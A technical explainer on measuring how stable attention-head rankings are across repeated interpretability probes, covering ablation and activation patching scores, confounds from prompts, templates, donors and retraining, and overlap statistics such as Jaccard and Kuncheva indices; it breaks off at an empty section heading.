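# Recurring attention heads in small-sample probes: how to measure their stability and what it shows

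## Attention heads, head scores and what a ranking estimates

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that contain many small units called attention heads. These heads work in parallel and move information from one word of a text to another. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, and larger models have a thousand or more. To learn how a model produces some behaviour, researchers often score every head on a few prompts, rank the heads, and repeat this with other prompts. Some heads repeatedly rank near the top. What that recurrence shows depends on what the score measures and what quantity the ranking estimates.

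### What a head does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

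Only attention heads carry information between positions. A head does this in three steps:

1. It multiplies the stream at every position j by a matrix, which gives a value vector v_j = W_V x_j.
2. For each position i it takes a weighted average of those values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The attention weight A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j.
3. It multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O r_i, and adds that to the stream at position i.

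The weights A come from comparing a query at position i with a key at position j, which two further matrices compute. These two matrices determine which positions a head reads from, and the other pair determines what it copies and where in the stream it writes the copy.

In code, a layer usually concatenates the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of one vector per head, so it makes sense to remove one head and leave the others alone. The removal is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads. None of the top five heads it found were in the top five from the correct version.

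Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, but later layers respond nonlinearly to the total. Removing two heads together can therefore do more or less damage to the answer than the two separate removals added together.

Researchers score heads in the hope that a few account for a given behaviour, since a person can study five heads closely but not a thousand. Some results are encouraging. Given the prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", GPT-2 small continues with "Bob". *ObserverBench* (2026) lists three groups of heads that earlier work tied to this task: three "name movers" that promote "Bob", eight backups that compensate when the first three weaken, and two negative name movers that lower performance. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) removed eight of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M,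 and accuracy on a task about weighing written reports fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

However, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews about seven years of work on removing heads and finds both specialised heads and a great deal of redundancy. In some models, most heads can be removed with little effect on performance. Whether a particular behaviour depends on a small set of heads therefore has to be tested, and a ranking cannot test it, because it produces a top 20 whether or not such a set exists.

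### Scores that observe

The oldest head score is the attention weight, usually the average share of attention that a head gives to a particular kind of token. For example, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used symbol patterns such as AAABAAA and measured how much attention each head gave to the symbol that occurs once.

An attention weight measures where a head reads, but it is weak evidence that the head matters. One reason is that the value vector it multiplies in the steps above may be tiny or point in a direction that no later layer uses. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important when removed, while heads for rare words, which had lower average attention, were essential for unusual inputs.

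A second score is linear-probe accuracy. The researcher trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a head's output to predict some fact about the prompt, then tests it on other prompts. (A linear probe is different from a probe run, which is one scoring and ranking of all the heads.) In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) did this for heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifier for one Llama-3-8B head, L28H19 (layer 28, head 19), identified the kind of question about digits in the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92.

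This measures what information is available at a head, which the model may not use. *COMPASS* (2026) warns that choosing heads this way can select some that have no effect on the output, or an effect opposite to the intended one. The scores may also be close together. *HalluTracer* (2026) trained a probe on every head to predict whether an answer was truthful, and within a layer the heads' scores had a standard deviation below 8% of their mean in all three models tested. When scores are this close, the ranking depends on very small differences.

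### Measuring the answer

The remaining two scores come from changing a head and measuring how the output changes, usually in log-probability or logit difference.

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, measured in nats. A fall of 0.4 nats means the probability dropped by about a third. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Bob minus Alice. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels when comparing two tokens, so the logit difference equals log p(Bob) − log p(Alice).

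Log-probability and logit difference can give the same head different scores. A head that raises the logits of all names equally increases Bob's log-probability but leaves the logit difference unchanged, which is the main reason Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, prefer the logit difference. Log-probability also changes little when the model is already confident. If Bob and Alice are the only live options and Bob's probability goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-probability rises by less than 0.01 nats and the logit difference by 2.3. But the logit difference can rise merely because an intervention lowered the wrong answer's logit, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

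Cruder measures lose more information. Zhang and Nanda found that plain probability missed L11H10, one of the two negative name movers. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before the intervention, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Accuracy is even coarser, since a head can greatly lower the model's confidence without changing its top answer.

### Scores that intervene

Ablation means removing a head's contribution. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the head's output replaced, and takes the difference. Huang's score, which is typical, is the log-probability of the correct answer in the normal run minus its log-probability in the ablated run, averaged over the examples. A positive score means the head was helping.

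An ablation score can change with the value that replaces the head's output and the token positions where it is replaced. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, a value that the rest of the model may never have received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda call slightly more principled. Quirke removes a head at every token position, whereas Li and colleagues remove it only at the last one, so a head that acts early in the prompt could score high under the first procedure and near zero under the second.

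Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, the donor. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output swapped for the saved one, and see how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

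The researcher divides the change in logit difference from run 2 to run 3 by the gap between runs 1 and 2. The resulting fraction is zero if the patch had no effect and one if it fully restored the clean answer. The researcher then repeats run 3 for every head.

The swap can also go the other way, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, which tests something different. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other can still produce it. Restoring one head changes nothing if the answer needs both. Patching in only one direction can therefore give a relevant head a score of zero.

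Ablation finds heads that matter to the answer for any reason, while patching finds only those that carry whatever differs between two prompts. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the donor is "The Louvre is in", patching finds heads that handle the landmark. Changing the donor to an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt makes it find heads that handle the language instead.

Patching every head separately takes one run per head, which requires a lot of compute in a large model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* approximates the results for all heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. Each head's score is the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs, multiplied element by element by the gradient of the outcome with respect to that output (how fast the outcome changes as the output changes), then summed. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for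 scoring heads at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation treats the model as locally linear. Nanda reports that it works decently for small pieces such as head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream, and he suggests using it to find candidates to check with real patching. A later variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs to handle nonlinearity better.

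### What the ranking estimates

Hardly anyone wants to make a claim about eight particular prompts. The claim is usually about a whole class of them: sentences with two names, say, or sums of two small numbers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write down the quantity that such a claim needs. If S(h, x, x′) is the score of head h on prompt x with donor x′, the head's population importance is

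μ(h) = E[S(h, x, x′)],

the expected score over all the prompts and donors that the claim covers. (Zero ablation has no donor. In mean ablation the reference prompts play that part.) A probe run averages S over a few prompts and so estimates μ(h), with an error that depends on how much the score varies from prompt to prompt, and Méloux and colleagues find that causal scores vary a good deal.

The definition should include the donors because changing them changes the quantity being estimated, however many prompts one uses. In the task with two names, Zhang and Nanda found that patching identified at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the giver's name. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the recipient's name, almost every variant of the method found all three. The two results measure different quantities for the same heads, so neither is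 a sampling error.

Opposite effects can also cancel in an expectation. A head that helps by 1 nat on half the prompts and hurts by 1 nat on the other half has a population importance of zero.

An invented example, which later sections reuse, illustrates how ranking affects the estimates. A model has 1,024 heads, in 32 layers of 32. A researcher does ten probe runs of eight prompts each, and in every run ranks all the heads and keeps the top 20. One head, L14H10, appears in six of the ten lists.

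Within a single run, each head starts with eight scores, which may be far apart. Averaging them discards that spread, and ranking the averages discards the distances between heads, so the top head gets rank 1 whether its lead is large or small. The cut at 20 then reduces each rank to in or out of the list. Suppose the heads at ranks 20 and 21 have averages of 0.031 and 0.030 nats, and either average could easily be off by 0.02. Only the first head goes into the list, which doesn't record how close the second one was. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about circuits, which are sets of components and their connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. They note that the selection step can amplify small fluctuations in the scores into large differences in the result.

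Li and colleagues state that if every head's estimate lies within η of its true value, the estimated top 20 is certain to be the true top 20 when the true scores at ranks 20 and 21 are more than 2η apart, because each estimate can move toward the other by at most η. There may not be a gap that large at rank 20 or at any other cutoff a researcher picks. Among heads of similar importance, the cutoff also selects those that happened to score highest on these eight prompts, so their scores in that run tend to be too high. Huang avoids this bias by using one half of the examples to choose heads and the other half to measure their effect.

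### Three questions about one head

If L14H10 ranked high in six runs out of ten, a reader might conclude that the head will rank high again on new prompts of the same kind, that intervening on it changes the behaviour, or that it performs some named computation, such as copying a name. Each claim needs different evidence, and researchers have developed more finely graded hierarchies of causal claims.

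Huang's study tested GPT-2 small on strings of four words, a full stop and the first three words again, where the right answer is the fourth word. The rankings of all 144 heads on two halves of the data, 100 examples each, had a correlation of 0.974, so heads that ranked high on one half also tended to rank high on the other. Removing one of the top five heads worsened performance on the held-out half by 0.412 nats on average, against 0.029 for heads drawn at random, so these heads affect the answer. The task is a textbook case for "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, but Huang declines to say that the five heads compute induction because neither result shows what they do.

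Whether a consistently high rank is evidence that a head affects the output depends on the score. If the score is an ablation effect, removing a head that keeps ranking high is already known to change the output on those prompts. If the score is an attention weight or a linear probe's accuracy, a head could rank first in all ten lists without having any effect on the output.

Even careful causal work can leave the third question unanswered. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) blocked head L30H11 in the model Qwen3-14B from accessing an earlier mention of an item in the text. This established that the head affects the model's decision by reading that mention, but not that the decision depends on which item the mention names, and the paper limits its claim accordingly.

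## Choosing what changes between repeated probes

Recurrence shows only that a head's rank stays high despite whatever the researcher changed between runs. L14H10 appeared in six of the ten top-20 lists. Appearing in all ten would mean a lot if the runs used different sentences, wordings and donors, but nothing if they all used the same eight prompts. A researcher can change the prompts, their template, the donors or the model itself, and each change supports a different claim.

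### Seeds that change nothing

Changing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, affects a ranking only if some step draws random numbers. Zero ablation on a fixed set of prompts has no such step. The model computes the same probabilities every time, and the average of eight scores doesn't depend on the order of the prompts. Shuffling the prompts under ten seeds therefore gives ten identical rankings, apart from rounding errors. Any two of the top-20 lists have a Jaccard index (the number of heads they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one list) of 1.

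If the seed changes nothing in the probe, the runs will agree perfectly even when every score is noise, so their agreement is no evidence about the heads. Some seeds do change something, as in mean ablation, where the seed may pick the reference prompts used to compute the average. Agreement then shows that the ranking is not sensitive to the choice of reference prompts, but the researcher still hasn't tried any new test prompts. Anyone who reports that a list held up "across five seeds" should also say what the seed controlled.

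### New prompts from one template

Many repeated probes draw new prompts from one template, a fixed sentence pattern such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to", with the blanks filled from lists of words. If the same heads keep ranking high, the researcher can claim only that they rank high on sentences with this pattern and words from these lists. Even this claim needs independent runs, meaning that the errors in one run's scores give no information about the errors in another's.

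Runs that share prompts are not independent. Suppose the researcher has written 20 prompts and draws eight at random for each run. Each prompt in one run has an 8/20 chance of being in another, so two runs share 8 × 8/20 = 3.2 prompts on average. If a head's score varies across prompts with variance σ², the mean of one run has variance σ²/8, and each shared prompt adds σ²/64 to the covariance of the two means. With m shared prompts, the correlation between the means is

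(mσ²/64) / (σ²/8) = m/8,

which averages 3.2/8 = 0.4.

This correlation doesn't depend on what a head does, so it applies equally to a head whose population importance is zero. If such a head happens to score very high on three of the 20 prompts, it will tend to enter the top 20 whenever a run includes those three, and it will seem to recur.

Adding runs from the same pool of 20 prompts doesn't solve the problem. As the number of runs grows, a head's average score converges on its mean over the pool, so the ranking converges on the pool's ranking rather than the population's. The pool mean estimates the head's population importance with a standard error of σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's score across prompts. More runs can't reduce this error. Ten runs of eight prompts from the pool have a standard error of 0.24σ, about the same as 17 independent prompts,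 compared with 0.11σ for ten runs that use 80 different prompts.

The remedy is to give every run its own prompts, which takes 80 here. A researcher who has only 20 can compare two separate sets of ten and then report a single ranking from all 20. Bootstrapping, which Méloux and colleagues use, also reuses prompts, but it does so to estimate how far off the pool's mean may be. Different prompts can still be too alike. If all 80 use the same four names, a head that responds oddly to one name will have the same error in many prompts.

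Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, resampled prompts on a much larger scale. For each task they built a dataset of about 10,000 examples, took four subsets of 1,000, and found a circuit from each. They calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits, separately for each template. If they drew each subset separately from the full dataset, two subsets share 100 examples on average. By the calculation above, that gives a correlation of only 0.1, so shared examples explain little of the agreement they found.

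Their main interest was in how far the scoring method affects that agreement. They compared two methods that score edges, the connections between components, rather than whole heads. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) is the established one, and CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching) is their own. Both move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps, and at each step k measure an activation a_k on the edge and the gradient g_k of the outcome with respect to it. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

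(a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ_k g_k.

CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

Σ_k g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k).

CEAP and EAP-IG give different scores when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose it rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 during the first step and 0 during the second. The outcome changes by 0.9, which matches CEAP's score, while EAP-IG's score is 0.5. Wu and colleagues prove that when an outcome is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by true effect size, whereas EAP-IG may not.

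In tests on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with three tasks, CEAP's circuits agreed across subsets about as much as EAP-IG's or more. They also reproduced the models' behaviour about as well, which matters because a score that ignored the prompts would produce the same circuit for every subset without being a better method. Some of the disagreement between EAP-IG's circuits therefore came from the method rather than the sample of prompts, and Jaccard indices are hard to compare between studies that scored components differently.

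The choice of score can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored 1,000 prompts one at a time for each of six tasks in five models. They kept the top 10% of components for each prompt, counting both attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between the attention layers, which process each position separately). With EAP-IG, components that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's list. But EAP-IG and another scoring method, relevance patching, produced circuits for the same task with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

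These figures are a poor guide to heads alone, because MLP blocks made up much of many circuits and over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in two Gemma models. But they show why testing a component on new prompts from one task can't establish that it is specific to that task. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits. A researcher who wants to call L14H10 a head for copying names should also score it on prompts unrelated to names.

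### New templates

People usually state a claim about a task, such as "this head helps the model decide who received the gift", and a task has many possible wordings. Prompts from one template can't support such a claim, however many there are. Suppose a head's effect varies between templates with variance τ² and between prompts from the same template with variance σ². With N prompts divided equally among T randomly chosen templates, the variance of the head's mean score is

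τ²/T + σ²/N.

More prompts reduce only the second term. If τ is 0.02 nats and σ is 0.04, 80 prompts from one template give a standard error of 0.020 nats. Spreading the same 80 prompts evenly over eight templates reduces it to 0.008. The precision of a claim about the task therefore often depends mainly on the number of templates.

Wu and colleagues found a case where τ must be very large. They took 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, written in several templates, and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the two other tasks tested and in Pythia-160M.

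They conclude that a single circuit for a task may not exist. Researchers have generally averaged scores over several templates, assuming that one circuit handles them all. If each template can activate a different circuit, and people can write endless templates, then no dataset can cover the task. This is a practical worry for interventions. When Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

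As a possible fix, they also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that such a model would have to handle all templates with one circuit. Sparser models did have more overlap between templates. But overlap between different tasks also rose, by a similar amount in one of the comparisons, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

The rival proposal is to accept that circuits depend on the template and study them one template at a time. Wu and colleagues attribute it to Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), who trace a circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by working out which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. They used the task with two names, in 15 wordings and with the recipient's name either before or after the giver's, and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity.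 In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clusters according to the order of the names, with no clear effect of wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters according to wording. The researchers summarise each cluster by the circuit closest on average to the others in it.

Both groups agree that circuits depend on templates. Franco and colleagues consider a cluster a sensible thing to study. Wu and colleagues consider the need for clusters a defect in the model, since a person would solve all of these prompts with one procedure. They also point out that there is no principled way to tell which templates share a circuit. Working by cluster is therefore fine for templates that someone has already tested, but it gives no way to predict what happens with a new one.

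The clusters also show that a head can recur across templates while the mechanism that feeds it changes, which a count of recurring heads would miss. L9H9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, appears in the circuits for both name orders, but the signals it receives from earlier components differ sharply between the two. When the recipient comes second, Franco and colleagues find that L9H9 relies on a feature that their automated method describes as marking the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, it relies on more general cues about sentence structure. They call these descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive, but the difference in inputs doesn't depend on them.

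Near-zero overlap is probably an extreme case. For *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested whether it also worked on other variants of the same task, in up to three models. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and seven in neither. Even for those seven, the median Jaccard index between the two circuits' edges was 0.45. The overlap may be higher partly because Rai and colleagues averaged over hundreds of prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt. For one task, completing a repeated sequence, every pair transferred in both directions. The effect of a template therefore has to be measured for each task and model.

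Mixing templates within each run can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two tasks that rely on different circuits, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a corrupted prompt. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so its high scores on both tasks don't show that they share a mechanism. A top 20 from mixed templates can likewise combine heads from two mechanisms.

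It is therefore better to give each run a single template and report recurrence by template. L14H10 appeared in six of ten runs, but these might be all six runs on one template and none of the four on another, in which case the overall rate of 60% would describe neither template.

To find the groups without relying on templates, Rai and colleagues suggest clustering the prompts by their pattern of edge scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses. That caution is especially important when counting recurrence, because prompts grouped by similar scores will naturally have similar top heads. So recurrence has to be measured on new prompts, assigned to groups by a rule that doesn't use the scores being counted.

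### New donors

Activation patching adds another source of variation because each prompt needs a donor. Researchers often randomly pair prompts with donors once and never revisit the pairing.

In one experiment in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) used 140 prompts about objects that swap places and repeated the test under four random pairings. The experiment patched 42 components of the model Qwen3.6-27B, including the residual stream at several layers, whole attention and MLP blocks, and individual heads. It measured how highly a readout from a later layer ranked the donor's value, to test whether a component carried that information forward rather than whether it changed the answer. For each pairing, Mazaheri applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which corrects for testing many components at once and aims to keep false positives to 5% of those declared significant.

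The four pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 components were significant in all four. A study with a single pairing would have reported between one and nine components that were not significant in at least one of the others. Twelve components were unstable, and ten of these were individual heads in layer 39, with effects of 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The residual stream at that layer had an effect of 0.035 to 0.051. Results were stable for the stream, for whole blocks and for one head, L39H15, whose effect was about a fifth of the stream's.

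An unstable head may still have a real effect. If a head's true effect gave it an even chance of reaching significance in each pairing, and the pairings were independent, it would reach significance in all four only one time in 16. The list of 14 stable components is therefore conservative, and the other 12 remain unresolved. For small effects like these, a researcher can give each prompt several donors and average the results, although each extra donor requires another patched run for each head.

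If a head recurs when prompts are randomly paired with new donors, that is evidence that the result doesn't depend on which donor each prompt happened to get. Redrawing donors by the same rule doesn't change the population importance μ(h), so researchers can average over the draws. The evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of donor, because those change what μ(h) measures.

### Retrained models

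All the repeats so far use one trained model, which is enough for a claim about that model. To claim that training tends to produce a certain head, a researcher needs several models with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. The researcher can't compare the lists from these models by head index.

The heads in a layer start with random weights from the same distribution, and the layer adds their outputs together. Swapping all the weights of head 10 with those of head 3 therefore leaves the model's output exactly the same, so training has no reason to give a particular job to head 10. Suppose every retrained model developed one equivalent of L14H10 somewhere in layer 14. With 32 heads in the layer, it would have index 10 in about one model in 32. A researcher who compared lists by index would find almost no recurrence, although every model had the head.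 (Fine-tuned copies of one model are different, because they all start from the same trained weights.)

A head's layer number carries some meaning because layers run in a fixed order, but it can vary between training runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, but their layers were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

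One way round the problem is to match heads by what they do. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, a paper at the ICML conference, match them by their attention patterns:

1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention weights, A_ij in the notation used earlier, for every pair of positions.
2. For a head in the first model and a candidate in the same layer of the second, compute the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights on each prompt and average over the prompts. A value of 1 means that the patterns are identical up to scale.
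3. Keep the similarity of the best-matching candidate.
4. Repeat this for all the other retrained models and average the results to get the head's stability.

One study covered 26 combinations of architecture and training method, with two to twelve layers. Each combination was trained from different starting weights 50 times, or five times for each of the two versions of GPT-2 small.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with model depth and was largest in models with eight and twelve layers. Letting a head match candidates from any layer raised measured stability slightly but didn't change the pattern. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so measurements on short prompts may overstate stability on long ones.

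Weight decay, a training technique that keeps shrinking a model's weights towards zero, made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues compared the optimizer Adam with AdamW, a version with weight decay. AdamW clearly increased stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but only slightly in two- and four-layer models with MLP blocks. Where the gains were clear, it had little effect on how well the models predicted text. Weight decay probably helps by limiting the growth of the weights, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Two models that predict text equally well can therefore differ in how reproducible their heads are because of a training setting that an interpretability researcher might not think to check.

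Stability measures how similar attention patterns are, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads reappear. Even unrelated patterns have some similarity because attention weights are never negative, and taking the best of eight or sixteen candidates raises the score further. The method also doesn't require one-to-one matches, so two heads in one model can match the same head in another. And because it compares only where heads read, two heads that match well may still write different things to the residual stream.

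For a ranking based on ablation, matching heads is only the first step. The second is to ablate the best-matching head in each retrained model and check whether it also ranks high there. Matching may be hardest for the heads that matter most. When Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, they found signs that less stable heads in later layers had larger effects on the model's predictions, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

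## Counting recurrence and comparing it with chance

L14H10 reached the top 20 in six of ten runs. To judge that count, a researcher needs to know how well the ten lists agree overall and how often a head would appear six times by chance. Statisticians have studied both problems for about two decades in feature selection, which means choosing which variables, such as genes, to use to predict an outcome. A top-20 list of heads has the same form as a list of selected genes, so most of their formulas apply here too.

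All the summaries of the lists start from a table with one row per run and one column per head. The entry z_rh is 1 if head h is in the top-k set of run r and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the table has M = 10 rows, n = 1,024 columns, and k = 20 ones in each row.

### Selection frequency

The selection frequency of a head is the average of its column:

f_h = (1/M) Σ_r z_rh.

L14H10 made the list in six of ten runs, a recurrence rate of 0.6. This rate estimates the probability that the head would make the list in a new run, but ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.88.

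That probability also applies only to runs of eight prompts. As the number of prompts per run grows, L14H10's selection frequency will approach 1 if its population importance ranks 15th and 0 if it ranks 25th. Frequencies from studies that used different numbers of prompts per run therefore aren't directly comparable.

Reporting each head's median rank beside its frequency costs nothing and recovers much of what the cutoff at 20 discards.

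### Overlap between lists

To describe the lists as a whole, researchers usually take the Jaccard index of every pair and average. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If A and B are two top-20 sets that share r heads, then

J(A, B) = r / (2k − r),

so two sets that share eight heads have an index of 8/32 = 0.25.

The Jaccard index rises with set size, even for random sets. Two random sets of 20 heads share an average of about 0.4 heads (20²/1,024), which gives an index of about 0.01. Two random sets of 512 heads share about 256, which gives an index of 0.33, higher than the 0.25 above. In a real study, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), one comparison of groups of connections had a random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77.

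Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this by measuring how far the overlap has moved from its chance value towards its maximum:

K(A, B) = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n).

Identical sets score 1, and independent random sets score about 0 whatever their size. With eight shared heads out of 20, the index is (8 − 0.39)/(20 − 0.39) = 0.39.

Chance can't explain a score of 0.39, because two random top-20 sets would share eight or more heads only about once in two billion tries. But if a researcher published either list, 12 of its 20 heads would be ones the other run didn't select. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) borrows a scale from studies of agreement between human raters, on which anything under 0.40 is poor and anything over 0.75 is excellent. These cutoffs are only conventions, but by them 0.39 is poor agreement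 despite the tiny p-value.

Nogueira and colleagues also list five properties that a measure of stability should have:

- It is defined for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
- It falls as the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
- It has fixed upper and lower bounds.
- It reaches its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then.
- It has a constant expected value when the selection is random.

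They checked 15 published measures, and none had all five properties. Jaccard lacks only the last, and Kuncheva's index lacks only the first. Their own measure has all five. When every list has the same length, as top-20 lists do, it equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. It also comes with a confidence interval that treats each run as an independent observation. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow, because each run appears in nine of them.

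Their work also contains an identity that links overlap to selection frequency. The average number of heads that two lists share is

k − Σ_h [M/(M − 1)] f_h (1 − f_h).

A head that appears in every list or in none contributes nothing to the sum, so only the heads in between reduce the overlap. One can therefore calculate average overlap from the frequencies, but not the frequencies from average overlap. If eight heads appear in every list and the remaining 12 places go to random heads, two lists share about eight heads. If every list is instead a random draw of 20 from the same 50 heads, two lists again share 20 × 20/50 = 8 on average, and the Jaccard and Kuncheva indices hardly change. In this second case, no head in the pool is more likely to be selected than another, yet about eight of them will appear in six or more of the ten lists by chance. If a paper reports only a mean Jaccard index,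 readers cannot tell these cases apart.

Tied scores can also inflate overlap. Sorting code often breaks ties by position in the array, so it favors the same heads in every run. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, many heads had equal scores, and the top-ten sets overlapped heavily when the code broke ties the same way each time but far less when it broke them at random. Log-probabilities rarely tie, but accuracy on eight prompts can take only nine values, and removing a single head usually won't change it. Anyone who ranks heads by accuracy should break ties at random, separately in each run.

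### All the heads or only the top

Spearman's correlation avoids the cutoff by using every head's rank. If d_h is the difference between a head's ranks in two runs and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_h d_h² / (n(n² − 1)).

With 1,024 heads, the top 20 make up 2% of the ranking and have little influence on ρ. A top-weighted measure called rank-biased overlap looks at the lists to every depth d, takes the share of heads that the two top-d sets have in common, and gives less weight to greater depths:

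RBO = (1 − w) Σ_d w^(d−1) |A_d ∩ B_d| / d.

With w = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight. Two invented pairs of rankings show how far the measures can diverge:

| Two rankings of 1,024 heads | Jaccard, top 20 | Spearman | RBO, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 in reverse order, the rest identical | 0 | 0.998 | under 0.01 |
| Top 20 identical, the rest in random order | 1 | about 0.06 | over 0.87 |

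The bottom row is a plausible outcome if 20 heads matter and the others have effects too small to rank with a few prompts. The top row is a reason for caution about high correlations such as Huang's 0.974 over 144 heads, which doesn't by itself show that the same five heads lead on both halves of the data.

Real disagreements are milder. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. The rank correlation between the two versions, across all connections between components, was similar for every model (0.69 to 0.72), but the Jaccard index of the top 50 connections varied more (0.39 to 0.61). The researchers attribute the difference to middling connections that move in and out of the very top.

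A fixed score threshold can also make the overlap between sets of heads low even when their scores are highly correlated. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) recorded how often each head helped carry information from an instruction to the answer, first following only the most-attended token at each step and then the top two. In layers 4 and 5 of one fine-tuned model, the heads' activity under the two settings correlated at 0.86 and 0.80. But the sets of heads active more than 10% of the time had a Jaccard index of only 0.19. Activity rose overall when they followed two tokens, so the overlap was probably low because many more heads crossed the threshold, while their order stayed much the same.

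Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho* that Spearman's correlation is the natural measure of stability when the final ranking comes from averaging each head's rank over the runs. For a claim about a few top heads, Spearman's correlation can only supplement an overlap measure. Rank-biased overlap suits such a claim better, but it depends on a parameter, w, which the researcher chooses and should set before seeing the results. It also gives the most weight to the order of the first few heads, which may be nearly random if their scores are almost equal.

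### How often chance repeats a head

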